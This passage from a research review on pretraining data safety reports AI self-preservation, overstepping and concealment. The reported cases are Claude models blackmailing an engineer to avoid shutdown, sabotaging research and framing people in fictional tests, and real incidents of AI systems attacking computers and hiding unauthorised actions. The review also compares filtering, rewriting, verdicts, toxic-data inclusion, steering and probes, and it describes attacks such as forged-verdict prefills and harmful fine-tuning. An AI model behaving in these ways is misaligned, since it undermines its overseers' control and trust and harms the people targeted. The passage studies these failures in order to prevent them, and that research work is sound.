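|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Strictly filtered | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Filtered, with verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model's training data had no sentences that went from an unsafe outcome to its cause. But the data did include warnings that drug B leads to heart failure, and the model had learned from the safe outcomes how to name a cause when given an effect. Combining the two gives the harmful answer. Post-training taught the model to refuse such questions, but the attacks got past the refusals, and the model could still produce the answer.

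Rewriting did worse than filtering because it kept the dangerous fact. The model can still learn which drug to use from a sentence that names the drug and calls the outcome dangerous. SafeLM rewrites moderately unsafe pages in a similar way, but turns the worst ones into refusals.

The strict filter stopped both attacks but reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model with verdicts scored 75.0%. The drop is partly due to the test, which includes questions about side effects that the filter removed from the training data. If such questions made up a third of the test and the model got them all wrong, its score would fall from 73.5% to about 49% even if it did as well as before on the rest. So the filter may have done little damage beyond removing those facts. Losing them still matters, because patients need to know about side effects.

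Prefilling the reply with a forged "Safe" verdict succeeded 7.6% of the time against the model with verdicts, compared with 3.6% for prefilling it with "The". The forged verdict succeeded 16.8% of the time in a harder version of the world, where drugs cause changes in the body and pairs of these changes cause the outcomes. A false verdict can mislead a model trained to rely on verdicts, so a provider would have to stop users from writing verdicts into the reply.

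This small experiment shows that a model can produce harmful answers that its pretraining text didn't contain. The researchers wrote all the text, so hidden examples can't explain the result. The experiment can't show how often this happens in large models trained on the web. The invented world makes harmful answers unusually easy to produce, because each one is just a harmless fact turned around, and the training text states each single-drug link in about 1,400 differently worded sentences. Making a real weapon takes many steps, some of which may appear in only a few documents. But a large model may reason much better than this 135-million-parameter one, which could make the problem worse at scale.

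The invented world also makes the verdicts look more effective than they would on web text, because its builders decided which outcomes are unsafe and could label every sentence correctly. On web text, a classifier has to make that decision and will sometimes be wrong. Verdicts also made attacks succeed less often on full-size models trained on real web pages, but only when the provider controlled how the model was fine-tuned and run.

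Ordinary filtering worked poorly in this world, which is consistent with the success of *Deep Ignorance*, whose filter was closer to the strict one. That filter removed most text on a narrow subject, including background facts from which a model might have worked out an answer. This is harder to do for medicine, where doctors often need the same facts that could hurt someone.

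## Leaving harmful text in and correcting the model afterwards

Filters, rewrites, tags and verdicts all require a developer to decide what counts as harmful before an expensive training run. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues at Harvard argue that developers can skip this step for toxic text, and may even benefit from adding more of it. Because few people use a base model uncorrected, Li and colleagues judge a model by its behaviour after correction. By that standard, a base model that writes more abuse is acceptable if the abuse is easier to suppress.

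Like Maini and colleagues, they observe that post-training bypasses what the model learned earlier without removing it, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If the knowledge of toxicity will remain anyway, a developer might as well strengthen it, so that the model can better detect when its own output turns toxic. A concept that is rare in the training text may have to share directions in the activations with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it then disturbs those too. Training on more toxic text should make the concept more distinct, so that suppressing it disturbs other concepts less.

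Late correction is also much easier to revise. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented post-training fixes for ten problems, such as deception and jailbreaks, using training runs of about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A developer can try dozens of such fixes in a week, but may not discover a mistake in a pretraining filter until the whole run is over.

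### Adding 4chan to clean web text

Li and colleagues tested their idea on Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. Their clean text came from C4, whose blocklist had removed pages with obscenities. Their toxic text came from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 percentage points, from 0% to 25%, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture. They consider 25% far too much for real use but included it to make sure the best share fell inside the range.

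The 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. The average score over eight benchmarks was 51% or 52% for every mixture. With the same number of training tokens, scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%, and the mixture with 20% 4chan data scored highest.

The main correction was inference-time intervention, a form of steering that acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olmo-1B has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. A linear probe for each head measures how well that head's activations separate toxic from harmless text. The researchers picked the top 30 heads and steered each one away from toxicity while the model wrote, with a strength of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong). Steering only these heads limits the damage to the model's other abilities. The parameters never change,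 so a provider can choose a new strength at any time. Other corrections also leave the parameters unchanged. The method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), for instance, adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100. To measure how much the correction worsened the model's predictions of ordinary web text, they computed its loss on such text, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. If the loss rises by 0.1, the model gives the correct tokens about 10% less probability on geometric average.

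### Toxicity with and without steering

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. The prompt in the second and seventh rows is a short instruction to be respectful, unbiased and free of toxic content.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, with prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
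| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, with prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the clean model, scoring almost 50% higher on RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering makes it the less toxic of the two, cutting its ToxiGen score by two thirds and the clean model's by only an eighth. The weakly steered 4chan model is even less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it has a lower loss.

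On ToxiGen, steered toxicity fell as the share of 4chan rose to 10%. Above 10% it rose again but stayed below the level of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues call 10% the sweet spot for models and corpora of this size, and advise developers to find their own by experiment.

The prompting results deserve more attention than the paper gives them. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction had almost no effect on the clean model but lowered the 4chan model's score from 46.1 to 24.8, with no change in loss. Prompting doesn't require fitting a steering direction, so this is fairly direct evidence that the 4chan model had a better representation of what it was instructed to avoid.

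The figures for strong steering are less impressive than they look. The 4chan model's loss rises from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the correct tokens get only

$$e^{-(3.23 - 2.62)} \approx 54\%$$

of their former probability. A model in that state writes noticeably worse text, and broken text rarely counts as toxic. The clean model keeps about 76% under the same setting.

It is fairer to compare models with similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). The 4chan model scores much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8, where lower is better) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With lighter steering, it does better on RealToxicityPrompts too, scoring 20.1 at a loss of 2.65. Interpolating between the clean model's results gives about 23.9 at the same loss.

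The gap on ToxiGen may be so much larger because Li and colleagues trained their probes for the attention heads on ToxiGen texts. If they took the steering directions from the same probes, as seems likely, the steering had an advantage on that test. They also selected the 10% mixture for its steered ToxiGen score, which makes that mixture look slightly better than it is. RealToxicityPrompts is the more independent test, and its results suggest a real but modest benefit that disappears as the steering gets stronger.

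### Fine-tuning and preference training

Most developers correct their models by further training, so Li and colleagues also tried two standard methods, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction datasets and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

| Share of 4chan | Fine-tuned, ToxiGen | Fine-tuned, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
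|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Including 4chan text in pretraining hardly helped supervised fine-tuning. The largest gains were about two points, too small to confirm with two seeds per mixture. The gain for DPO was large. At 10% 4chan, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half that of the clean model after the same training, while the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73. The methods differ possibly because supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate good answers, while DPO also trains it to avoid bad ones, which should work better if the model can recognize what is wrong with them.

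These DPO results are the best evidence in the paper for leaving toxic text in. DPO doesn't need a steering direction fitted to a test set, and on RealToxicityPrompts it beats medium steering (13.0 against 14.3) at a much lower loss. It is also the kind of training that real assistants go through.

### Compared with labels

Li and colleagues also trained models with Prabhumoye and colleagues' two labelling methods. MEDA, which puts toxicity scores into the text, reached 22.0 on ToxiGen and 28.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.71. INST, which uses a phrase in ordinary words, reached 19.0 and 30.1, with a loss of 2.73. The weakly steered 4chan model did better than both on all three measures. On RealToxicityPrompts, INST was barely better than the uncorrected clean model.

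This is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because the labelled models were only prompted with the desirable label, without steering or DPO. The paper also doesn't state whether their training corpus included any 4chan text. If it was C4 alone, the labeller would have found few toxic passages to mark, and the models could have learned little from the "toxic" label. A developer could label the 4chan posts, train on them and then steer the model, but the study did not include such a model. One reason the paper gives for preferring unlabelled text is that it keeps artificial strings out of the corpus.

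### Toxicity or something else about 4chan

4chan posts differ from C4's web pages in much more than toxicity. They are short, informal and argumentative, they reply to one another, and many are about politics. The models with 4chan text also trained on more tokens in total. Either difference could make a model easier to steer or more responsive to an instruction. A control model trained with the same quantity of posts from a polite forum would have helped considerably to rule out these explanations.

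The clean corpus also contained less abuse than the web text most developers start from, which may already have enough for a model to form a distinct concept of toxicity. With DPO, the first 5% of 4chan text accounted for well over half of the improvement on RealToxicityPrompts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against removing all abuse from a corpus than for adding a large amount.

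The benefit also depends on the correction staying in place. A company that runs the model on its own servers can steer every answer, but anyone who downloads the model can omit the steering, leaving a base model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text. DPO changes the parameters, but other people can train them further, which could undo the correction.

Nearly all of these tests measure rude or hateful text. The researchers also ran one automated attack with requests for harmful content. Strong steering made both models more resistant, the 4chan model somewhat more so, but at the strength that most damages its writing. These results are weak evidence of whether a model would withhold politely worded instructions for making a weapon.

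Evidence about dangerous knowledge supports removal instead. Rathi and Radford found that models were easier to train to refuse medical questions after token removal, and they contrast this with the toxicity result. The two findings are compatible, because a developer could remove rare technical facts and still keep the insults. Li and colleagues make no claim beyond toxicity and leave other unwanted traits to future work.

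### A larger model and a different kind of bad text

No one seems to have published a direct replication with a larger model. The closest study is by Tice and colleagues, who trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much text. They studied stories and discussion about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, which they suspected of teaching models to do the same.

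They compared four models. One trained on ordinary web text, and one on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The test presented a dilemma and two possible actions, such as building a successor system that serves its developers or one that secretly preserves the model's own values. On the questions that the synthetic documents covered, the base models chose the bad action at these rates:

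| Pretraining text | Bad action chosen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Afterwards, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Li and colleagues found the same reversal, and Tice and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may explain it. Post-training may correct unwanted behaviour more easily when the model has seen it more often.

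This result is only suggestive. The uncertainty that Tice and colleagues report covers different wordings of the questions, not repeated training runs, so the reversal could be an accident of one model. On questions that no synthetic document covered, the base model chose the bad action 40% of the time with or without the extra documents about bad AI. They also found that some other ways of adding such documents left the model worse even after post-training.

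Adding good examples worked far better than adding bad ones, so a developer who can add only one kind of document should choose the good kind. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Both models had ordinary, unfiltered web text as their base, so the result also supports the view that a developer need not clean the corpus first.

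### How far a correction carries

The case for late correction depends on post-training working in situations it did not cover. Anthropic has seen this both succeed and fail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company responded when its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

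The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant does the right thing. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers in which the assistant also reasons about its ethical obligations, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. With 85 million tokens of these answers, it fell to about 1%.

A third dataset matched this with only 3 million tokens, although it looked much less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice based on its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers, and the rate went back up to 19% when the researchers skipped the last step,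 in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters, after pretraining and before fine-tuning. Training on a large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well.

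Others have found similar effects. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model at the same stage on documents about its intended values changed what it learned from fine-tuning, so two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), training on beneficial traits improved results on a broad range of alignment tests. Prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour also had less effect on the resulting model than on a baseline trained with the same amount of compute.

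None of these experiments varied the amount of harmful text in pretraining, so they can't show that such text is harmless. Kutasov and colleagues blame pretraining for part of the problem. They think that when safety training leaves a gap, the model falls back on what it learned from web text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. As evidence, they note that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. If they are right, harmful text is tolerable only to the extent that post-training covers the situations a model will meet. But their remedy was to add good documents after pretraining, which did not require filtering the original corpus.

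Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

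This is consistent with the earlier results. *Teaching Claude Why* reports a clear case of poor generalisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone there, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues found training data whose effects generalise much better, but they say they don't fully understand why it works. A developer who leaves harmful text in relies on finding such data again for each new model, and on having tests broad enough to detect when it fails.

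## Whether harm becomes easier to read from the model's activations

The argument for leaving toxic text in the pretraining data is that training on more of it gives a model a sharper concept of toxicity. The argument for tags and rewritten pages includes a similar idea about harm in general. If either is right, a linear probe should separate harmful from harmless text better after such pretraining. Only two studies seem to have tested this directly, on models of about 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and both found a small improvement.

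### Why a rare concept may share a direction

A model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions can't keep all of their directions at right angles. Li and colleagues measure the resulting overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A feature's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature. It is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The formula uses the absolute value because features that point in opposite directions interfere with each other as much as features that point in the same direction. If a feature has an entanglement of 0.8, steering one unit along it also moves the activations 0.8 units forwards or backwards along the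 feature it overlaps with most.

One concept can become more distinct while others become more entangled. For example, three features in a plane are best spread out when their lines are 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If the features instead lie at 0, 80 and 100 degrees, the first has an entanglement of only 0.17, but the other two have 0.94.

For $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, with $N$ larger than $M$, there is a lower limit on how entangled the worst-placed feature must be:

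$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N - M}{(N - 1)M}}$$

Li and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects entanglement in a tiny transformer that passes only four numbers per token from layer to layer. Its training text came from three generators, which cycled through the same four symbols in different orders. Each generator could produce four distinct sequences, so the model had 12 features to fit into 4 dimensions. The lower limit is then

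$$\sqrt{\frac{12 - 4}{11 \times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

Twelve directions can't quite reach this limit, since the best possible arrangement in four dimensions gives 0.5.

The researchers made one generator rare, varied how much text it contributed, and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When the rare generator contributed little, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply to around the average of the other features, about 0.8. Even those common features overlapped far more than they had to.

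The experiment makes the theory plausible, but a real model has much more room for features. If Olmo-1B had to fit a million features into the 1,024 dimensions that Li and colleagues give for it, the lower limit on entanglement would be 0.03, and even random directions would typically have an entanglement of only about 0.16. Lack of space therefore doesn't force toxicity to overlap heavily with another concept. Training might still produce that overlap, as it did in the tiny transformer, but this has to be measured.

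### Toxicity probes on Olmo-1B

Li and colleagues measured probe accuracy in Olmo-1B instead of entanglement. Measuring entanglement would have required finding the directions of many other features. High probe accuracy does not rule out entanglement. If toxicity shared a direction with informality, for example, a probe could still detect toxicity accurately in texts that were all equally informal, but steering would change the model's tone along with its toxicity.

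Researchers compared a model trained only on clean C4 text with one whose training text was 25% 4chan posts. They ran each model on 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had rated for toxicity. For each of the 384 attention heads, they trained a probe on the last-token activations from four fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest. Because people assigned the labels, the result doesn't depend on a labeller that also shaped the training data.

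On average, the probes were more accurate on the 4chan model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference. The paper gives no unit, but these must be percentage points, since accuracy as a fraction can't rise by more than 1. At the middle of the interval, about 0.9 points, the average probe classified about 17 more of the 1,792 test texts correctly. In an appendix, Li and colleagues call the overall increase slight. They trained only two models on each mixture, so it is hard to know how much a difference of this size depends on the random seed.

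Average accuracy across heads may be the wrong measure, however, because many heads have little to do with toxicity. The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy. The researchers steered only the 30 best heads, so a few much better heads could noticeably improve steering while barely changing the average.

The researchers also checked which words lie close to the toxicity direction. A model's output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the product of that vector with the final activations. For this test, they trained new probes on a set of online comments, chose the layer with the most accurate probe, and listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors were closest to that probe's direction. By their count, about 6 of the 50 were toxic for the clean model and about 11 for the 4chan model.

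It is hard to conclude much from this because the paper doesn't identify which tokens counted as toxic, and most of both lists consists of word fragments with no obvious meaning. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", while the clean model's includes "Gay". Those last three words refer to groups that are often targets of abuse, but the words are not themselves abusive. Toxicity classifiers mistake such words for abuse, and a model that learns about toxicity from 4chan may well make the same mistake.

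Li and colleagues also showed the models four examples and then asked them directly whether texts were toxic. The models' answers became more accurate as the share of 4chan text rose, but steering worked best at 10% and less well beyond that. This suggests that better recognition is not the only thing that makes toxicity easier to suppress. The probe comparison used the 25% model, so there is no published figure for how well probes did on the 10% model.

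### Probes after tags and rewritten pages

Sam and colleagues probed their 1.7-billion-parameter models for harm in general. The models received the new safety data from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all, and one set of models also had harmfulness tags. For each model, the researchers trained a probe on the last token of 500 safe and 500 unsafe web pages, labeled using GPT-4o-mini's safety scores.

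Starting earlier made safe and unsafe pages easier to separate in the last layer. The improvement was slight without tags and larger with them, and the model that had tags from the start reached the highest AUC.

The paper presents the AUCs only in charts, but the scales show that the models differ little. In the last layer, the AUCs range from about 0.785 to 0.815 for base models, and from about 0.79 to 0.825 after instruction tuning. Given 100 pairs of one safe and one unsafe page, the probe on the best base model would rank about three more pairs correctly than the probe on the worst. Sam and colleagues describe the separation as much cleaner, which seems too strong for a difference of this size.

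In the middle layer, the 13th, the values run from about 0.66 to 0.71 for base models and from 0.675 to 0.705 after instruction tuning. The researchers report similar trends there. The first-layer charts cover the widest range, from about 0.60 to 0.70, although the model has hardly begun to combine words, so a spread of several points can apparently arise without a deep understanding of harm.

The shaded bands around the results come from five seeds. Presumably only the probe was repeated, because each pretraining run took about a week on 32 GPUs. If so, the bands don't measure how much the AUC varies between models pretrained in the same way.

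The baseline matters more because, as in the tests of general ability, it was a model trained only on safe pages, which contained much less about harmful subjects in any form. The results therefore show an improvement over filtering, not over training on ordinary web text. The tagged models were probably also trained on more unsafe text in its original wording, since Sam and colleagues describe tagging as a way to introduce annotated unsafe data. Some of the benefit they attribute to tags could come from that text.

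### The tag as a built-in probe

There is a more basic problem with testing tags in the last layer. If $h$ stands for the final activations and $u_k$ for the output vector of token $k$, the model computes the probability of a tag as

$$P(\text{tag} \mid h) = \frac{\exp(u_{\text{tag}} \cdot h)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k \cdot h)}$$

Since tags appear only in unsafe text, training raises this probability when the text looks unsafe and lowers it when the text looks safe. The easiest way to do this is to make $u_{\text{tag}} \cdot h$ larger for unsafe text. A linear probe with weights $u_{\text{tag}}$ computes this same product, so a model that has learned to predict tags must have something close to a linear probe for harm in its last layer. The match isn't exact, because the sum in the denominator also varies from text to text.

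So a higher AUC there is partly a result of the training objective, and would appear even if the model had learned nothing about harm except how to predict the tag. The probe's labels strengthen the effect because they come from the same scoring scheme used to choose which pages to tag.

This is not a drawback for some uses. SafeBeam, for example, relies on this readout, so a provider using it benefits if the readout improves. The objection is to treating the AUC as evidence that the model has a better concept of harm in general.

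Tagging helped less than one would expect, given that the training objective and the labels both favoured it. One possible reason is that the probe had too little data. It fitted 2,048 weights, one for each number in the activations, to only 1,000 pages, and a probe with more weights than examples can easily fit chance patterns in its training set. Another is that a model trained with tags treats a long page without them as safer, as the calculation of tag probabilities showed. If the researchers gave the models the pages without tags, differences in length would have made the ranking less accurate. They could check both explanations without a new probe by ranking the pages by the probability the model assigns to the tag.

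Li and colleagues, who developed Safety Reflection Pretraining, found that inserting verdicts improved a model's accuracy at classifying text as safe or unsafe. But the model had practised writing such verdicts throughout pretraining, so the higher accuracy, though useful, doesn't show how the rest of the network represents harm.

Middle layers are a better place to look because they are further from the output vectors. Even in those layers, a model trained with tags has to prepare the information it needs to predict the tag, so the labels used to test it should also come from another source, such as human ratings. The most informative existing result may be the slight improvement without tags, because a model trained that way has no output vector for harm. However, the labels for that result still come from the scheme that selected pages for rewriting.

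### What probes find in ordinary models

Ordinary models already seem to represent harm fairly well, so curated pretraining may have less to add. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in base models from four families, then applied them to versions of those models that had been instruction-tuned or distilled (trained on another model's answers). The probes kept a similar AUC, although the direction that best separated harmful from safe requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Much of what such a probe detects is therefore already present before post-training.

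*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a comparable test on the base version of Llama-3-8B and two safety-trained versions. The probes readily separated 300 harmful requests from 300 ordinary instructions on all three models, even though the models clearly differed in how safely they answered.

But telling these two sets apart may not require any concept of harm. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violation, across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. They compared harmful prompts with ordinary instructions from a different dataset. The probe's AUC was very high even near the start of training, when the model's parameters were almost random, so at that stage the probe can only have used differences in wording and format.

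The researchers then rewrote the test prompts in different words, which lowered the early AUC for some kinds of harm from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. They got the most sensible results from pairs in which the safe prompt kept the structure of the harmful one and changed only the harmful content. On these pairs, the AUC was near chance for the untrained model and rose during training. When they also paraphrased the safe prompts, the suspiciously high early scores came back because the two sets now differed in style.

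The web pages that Sam and colleagues used are harder to separate than such prompts, since even their best probe had an AUC of just over 0.82. But safe and unsafe pages also differ in subject and style. A probe on an untrained model of the same design would show how much of that AUC comes from surface features.

Tsatsos found that probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, when tested on prompts they had not trained on. Better pretraining might reduce these errors. Average AUC on easy examples has little room to improve, so a study of curated pretraining would do better to test probes on requests like these.

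Maruyama and Pace also found that the seven kinds of harm never merged into a single direction. Privacy violations stayed far from the general direction for harm. A model that gets better at recognising insults may be no better at recognising a request for someone's home address, so the 4chan result may not generalise to harm as a whole.

### Separation through post-training

Developers may also be able to separate harmful behaviour from useful behaviour without changing pretraining at all. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for this separation in the parameters instead of the activations. For each parameter $W$, they calculated

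$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on harmful answers written by a jailbroken copy of it. This estimates what would happen if the researchers set the parameter to zero. If the score is negative, the loss would rise, so the parameter helps the model produce those answers. They took the parameters with the strongest negative scores, left out any that were important for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

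Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak. The models kept most of their general ability but followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions, such as those about personal finance. Removing parameters selected using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for violence. The same method could not remove factual knowledge as cleanly.

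The separation was much clearer in safety-trained models. In base models, removing harmful output generally reduced general ability more. Orgad and colleagues followed Olmo 3 7B through its training and found that, through supervised fine-tuning, the apparent separation depended largely on refusal and collapsed when they disabled refusals. From preference training (DPO) onwards, they could impair harmful output even in a model that could not refuse.

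They acknowledge that they had no control model with the same amount of extra training but no safety content. One instruction-tuned model without explicit safety training did show no separation once they disabled its refusals, which suggests that extra training alone isn't enough. So ordinary post-training probably achieves some of what supporters of labelled pretraining hope for, at least in the parameters. No one seems to have tried pruning a model pretrained with tags or verdicts, which would show whether these add anything.

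### Recognising harm and complying anyway

The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The researchers sometimes had to begin the answer because the model otherwise refused to discuss the request. Conversely, removing the parameters for refusal left the ability to produce harmful answers intact. Recognition, refusal and harmful output evidently depend on largely different parameters. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in the activations.

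A model can also stop refusing harmful requests while its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three assistants with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Afterwards, the models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. Probes in the late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97, almost the same as before fine-tuning.

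Tian and colleagues trained new probes after the fine-tuning, so the original direction may have changed. Some of the AUC may also reflect wording. Even so, the fine-tuning attack changed the models' behaviour almost completely but barely changed their probe scores, so a gain of a few hundredths in AUC is no reason on its own to expect a safer model. It could help a provider who uses a probe to monitor requests, because the monitoring doesn't depend on how the model responds.

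### The missing comparison

Neither of the two direct studies compares a model trained on labelled harmful text with one trained on the same text without labels. Li and colleagues added toxic text but no labels. Sam and colleagues compared training on curated data with training on safe pages only, and their tagged and untagged models probably differed in their training text as well as in the tags. The improvement in both studies could be due entirely to training on more text about harmful subjects.

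To separate these effects, researchers would need to pretrain one model on ordinary web text, another on the same text with tags, and a third on the same text with the harmful pages rewritten. They could then probe each model's middle layers using human labels and harmless texts that share the harmful ones' vocabulary. A first version might need no new pretraining, because anyone with access to Maini and colleagues' models could probe the one trained on the original pages and those trained on the curated data. That would compare the curated data as a whole with ordinary web text, but it would not isolate the effect of the tags.

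## Whether labels work better in pretraining than in fine-tuning

Labelling a whole pretraining corpus is hard to justify if the same labels work as well in fine-tuning, where they cost far less and are easy to change. Three studies compared a model trained with safety labels throughout pretraining to one that received them only late in training. The model with early labels behaved better in all three. But it had also seen many more labels, and in one study its pretraining text was different too.

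### Labels throughout, or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues switched ordinary models to conditional training after 50% or 90% of pretraining, and compared them with a model trained with "good" and "bad" tokens from the start. All the models had 124 million parameters and were trained on the same 3.32 billion tokens in the same order. The number of labelled tokens differed, as the table shows for the personal-information task. A score of 0.001 means about one detected name, address or similar item per 1,000 characters of generated text.

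| Part of training with labels | Labelled tokens | Personal-information score |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last 10% | About 330 million | 0.0023 |

The paper describes early labelling as two to three times as effective as labelling the last 10%, but the ratio between these scores is only about 1.8. On toxicity, the researchers tried five ways of using the scores in fine-tuning, and the best result was still clearly worse than the 0.0011 reached by the model trained with labels throughout.

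The early labels also helped against hostile prompts. In the personal information test, an automated attacker needed ten rounds to push the early-labelled model to the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one. The early-labelled model always did better than the model with labels only in the last 10% of training, and usually better than the one with labels only in the last half.

The "good" and "bad" tokens were new to the late models, and both their behaviour and their general ability got worse for about the first 100 million tokens after the switch. This handicap has little to do with what the models had learned from unlabelled text. For the model with only 330 million labelled tokens, it lasted almost a third of fine-tuning.

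In another respect, the comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage. Korbak and colleagues point out that 10% of the training budget is already a lot, since an instruction-tuning study they cite used between 0.2% and 1.6%. However, they left out reinforcement learning because their attempts did not match supervised fine-tuning, and they did not try DPO. In the Harvard experiments with 4chan text, DPO reduced toxicity far more than supervised fine-tuning did, so a stronger fine-tuning method might have narrowed the gap.

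Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour depends closely on how much feedback it receives in training. Their results support that, but they don't show that a label helps more early in training than late. The scores get worse as the number of labels falls, which is what one would expect if only the amount mattered. A better control would keep training the model that saw labels only late in training until it, too, had seen 3.32 billion labelled tokens. If it still leaked more personal information than the model that saw labels from the start, the early unlabelled text would be the likely reason.

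### Tags only in instruction tuning

Maini and colleagues report a much larger difference for their harmfulness tag. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the attack success rate was about 8% for a model trained with the tag in pretraining and about 30% for a model that was given it only in instruction tuning. They take this as evidence that late training cannot remove what a model has already learned.

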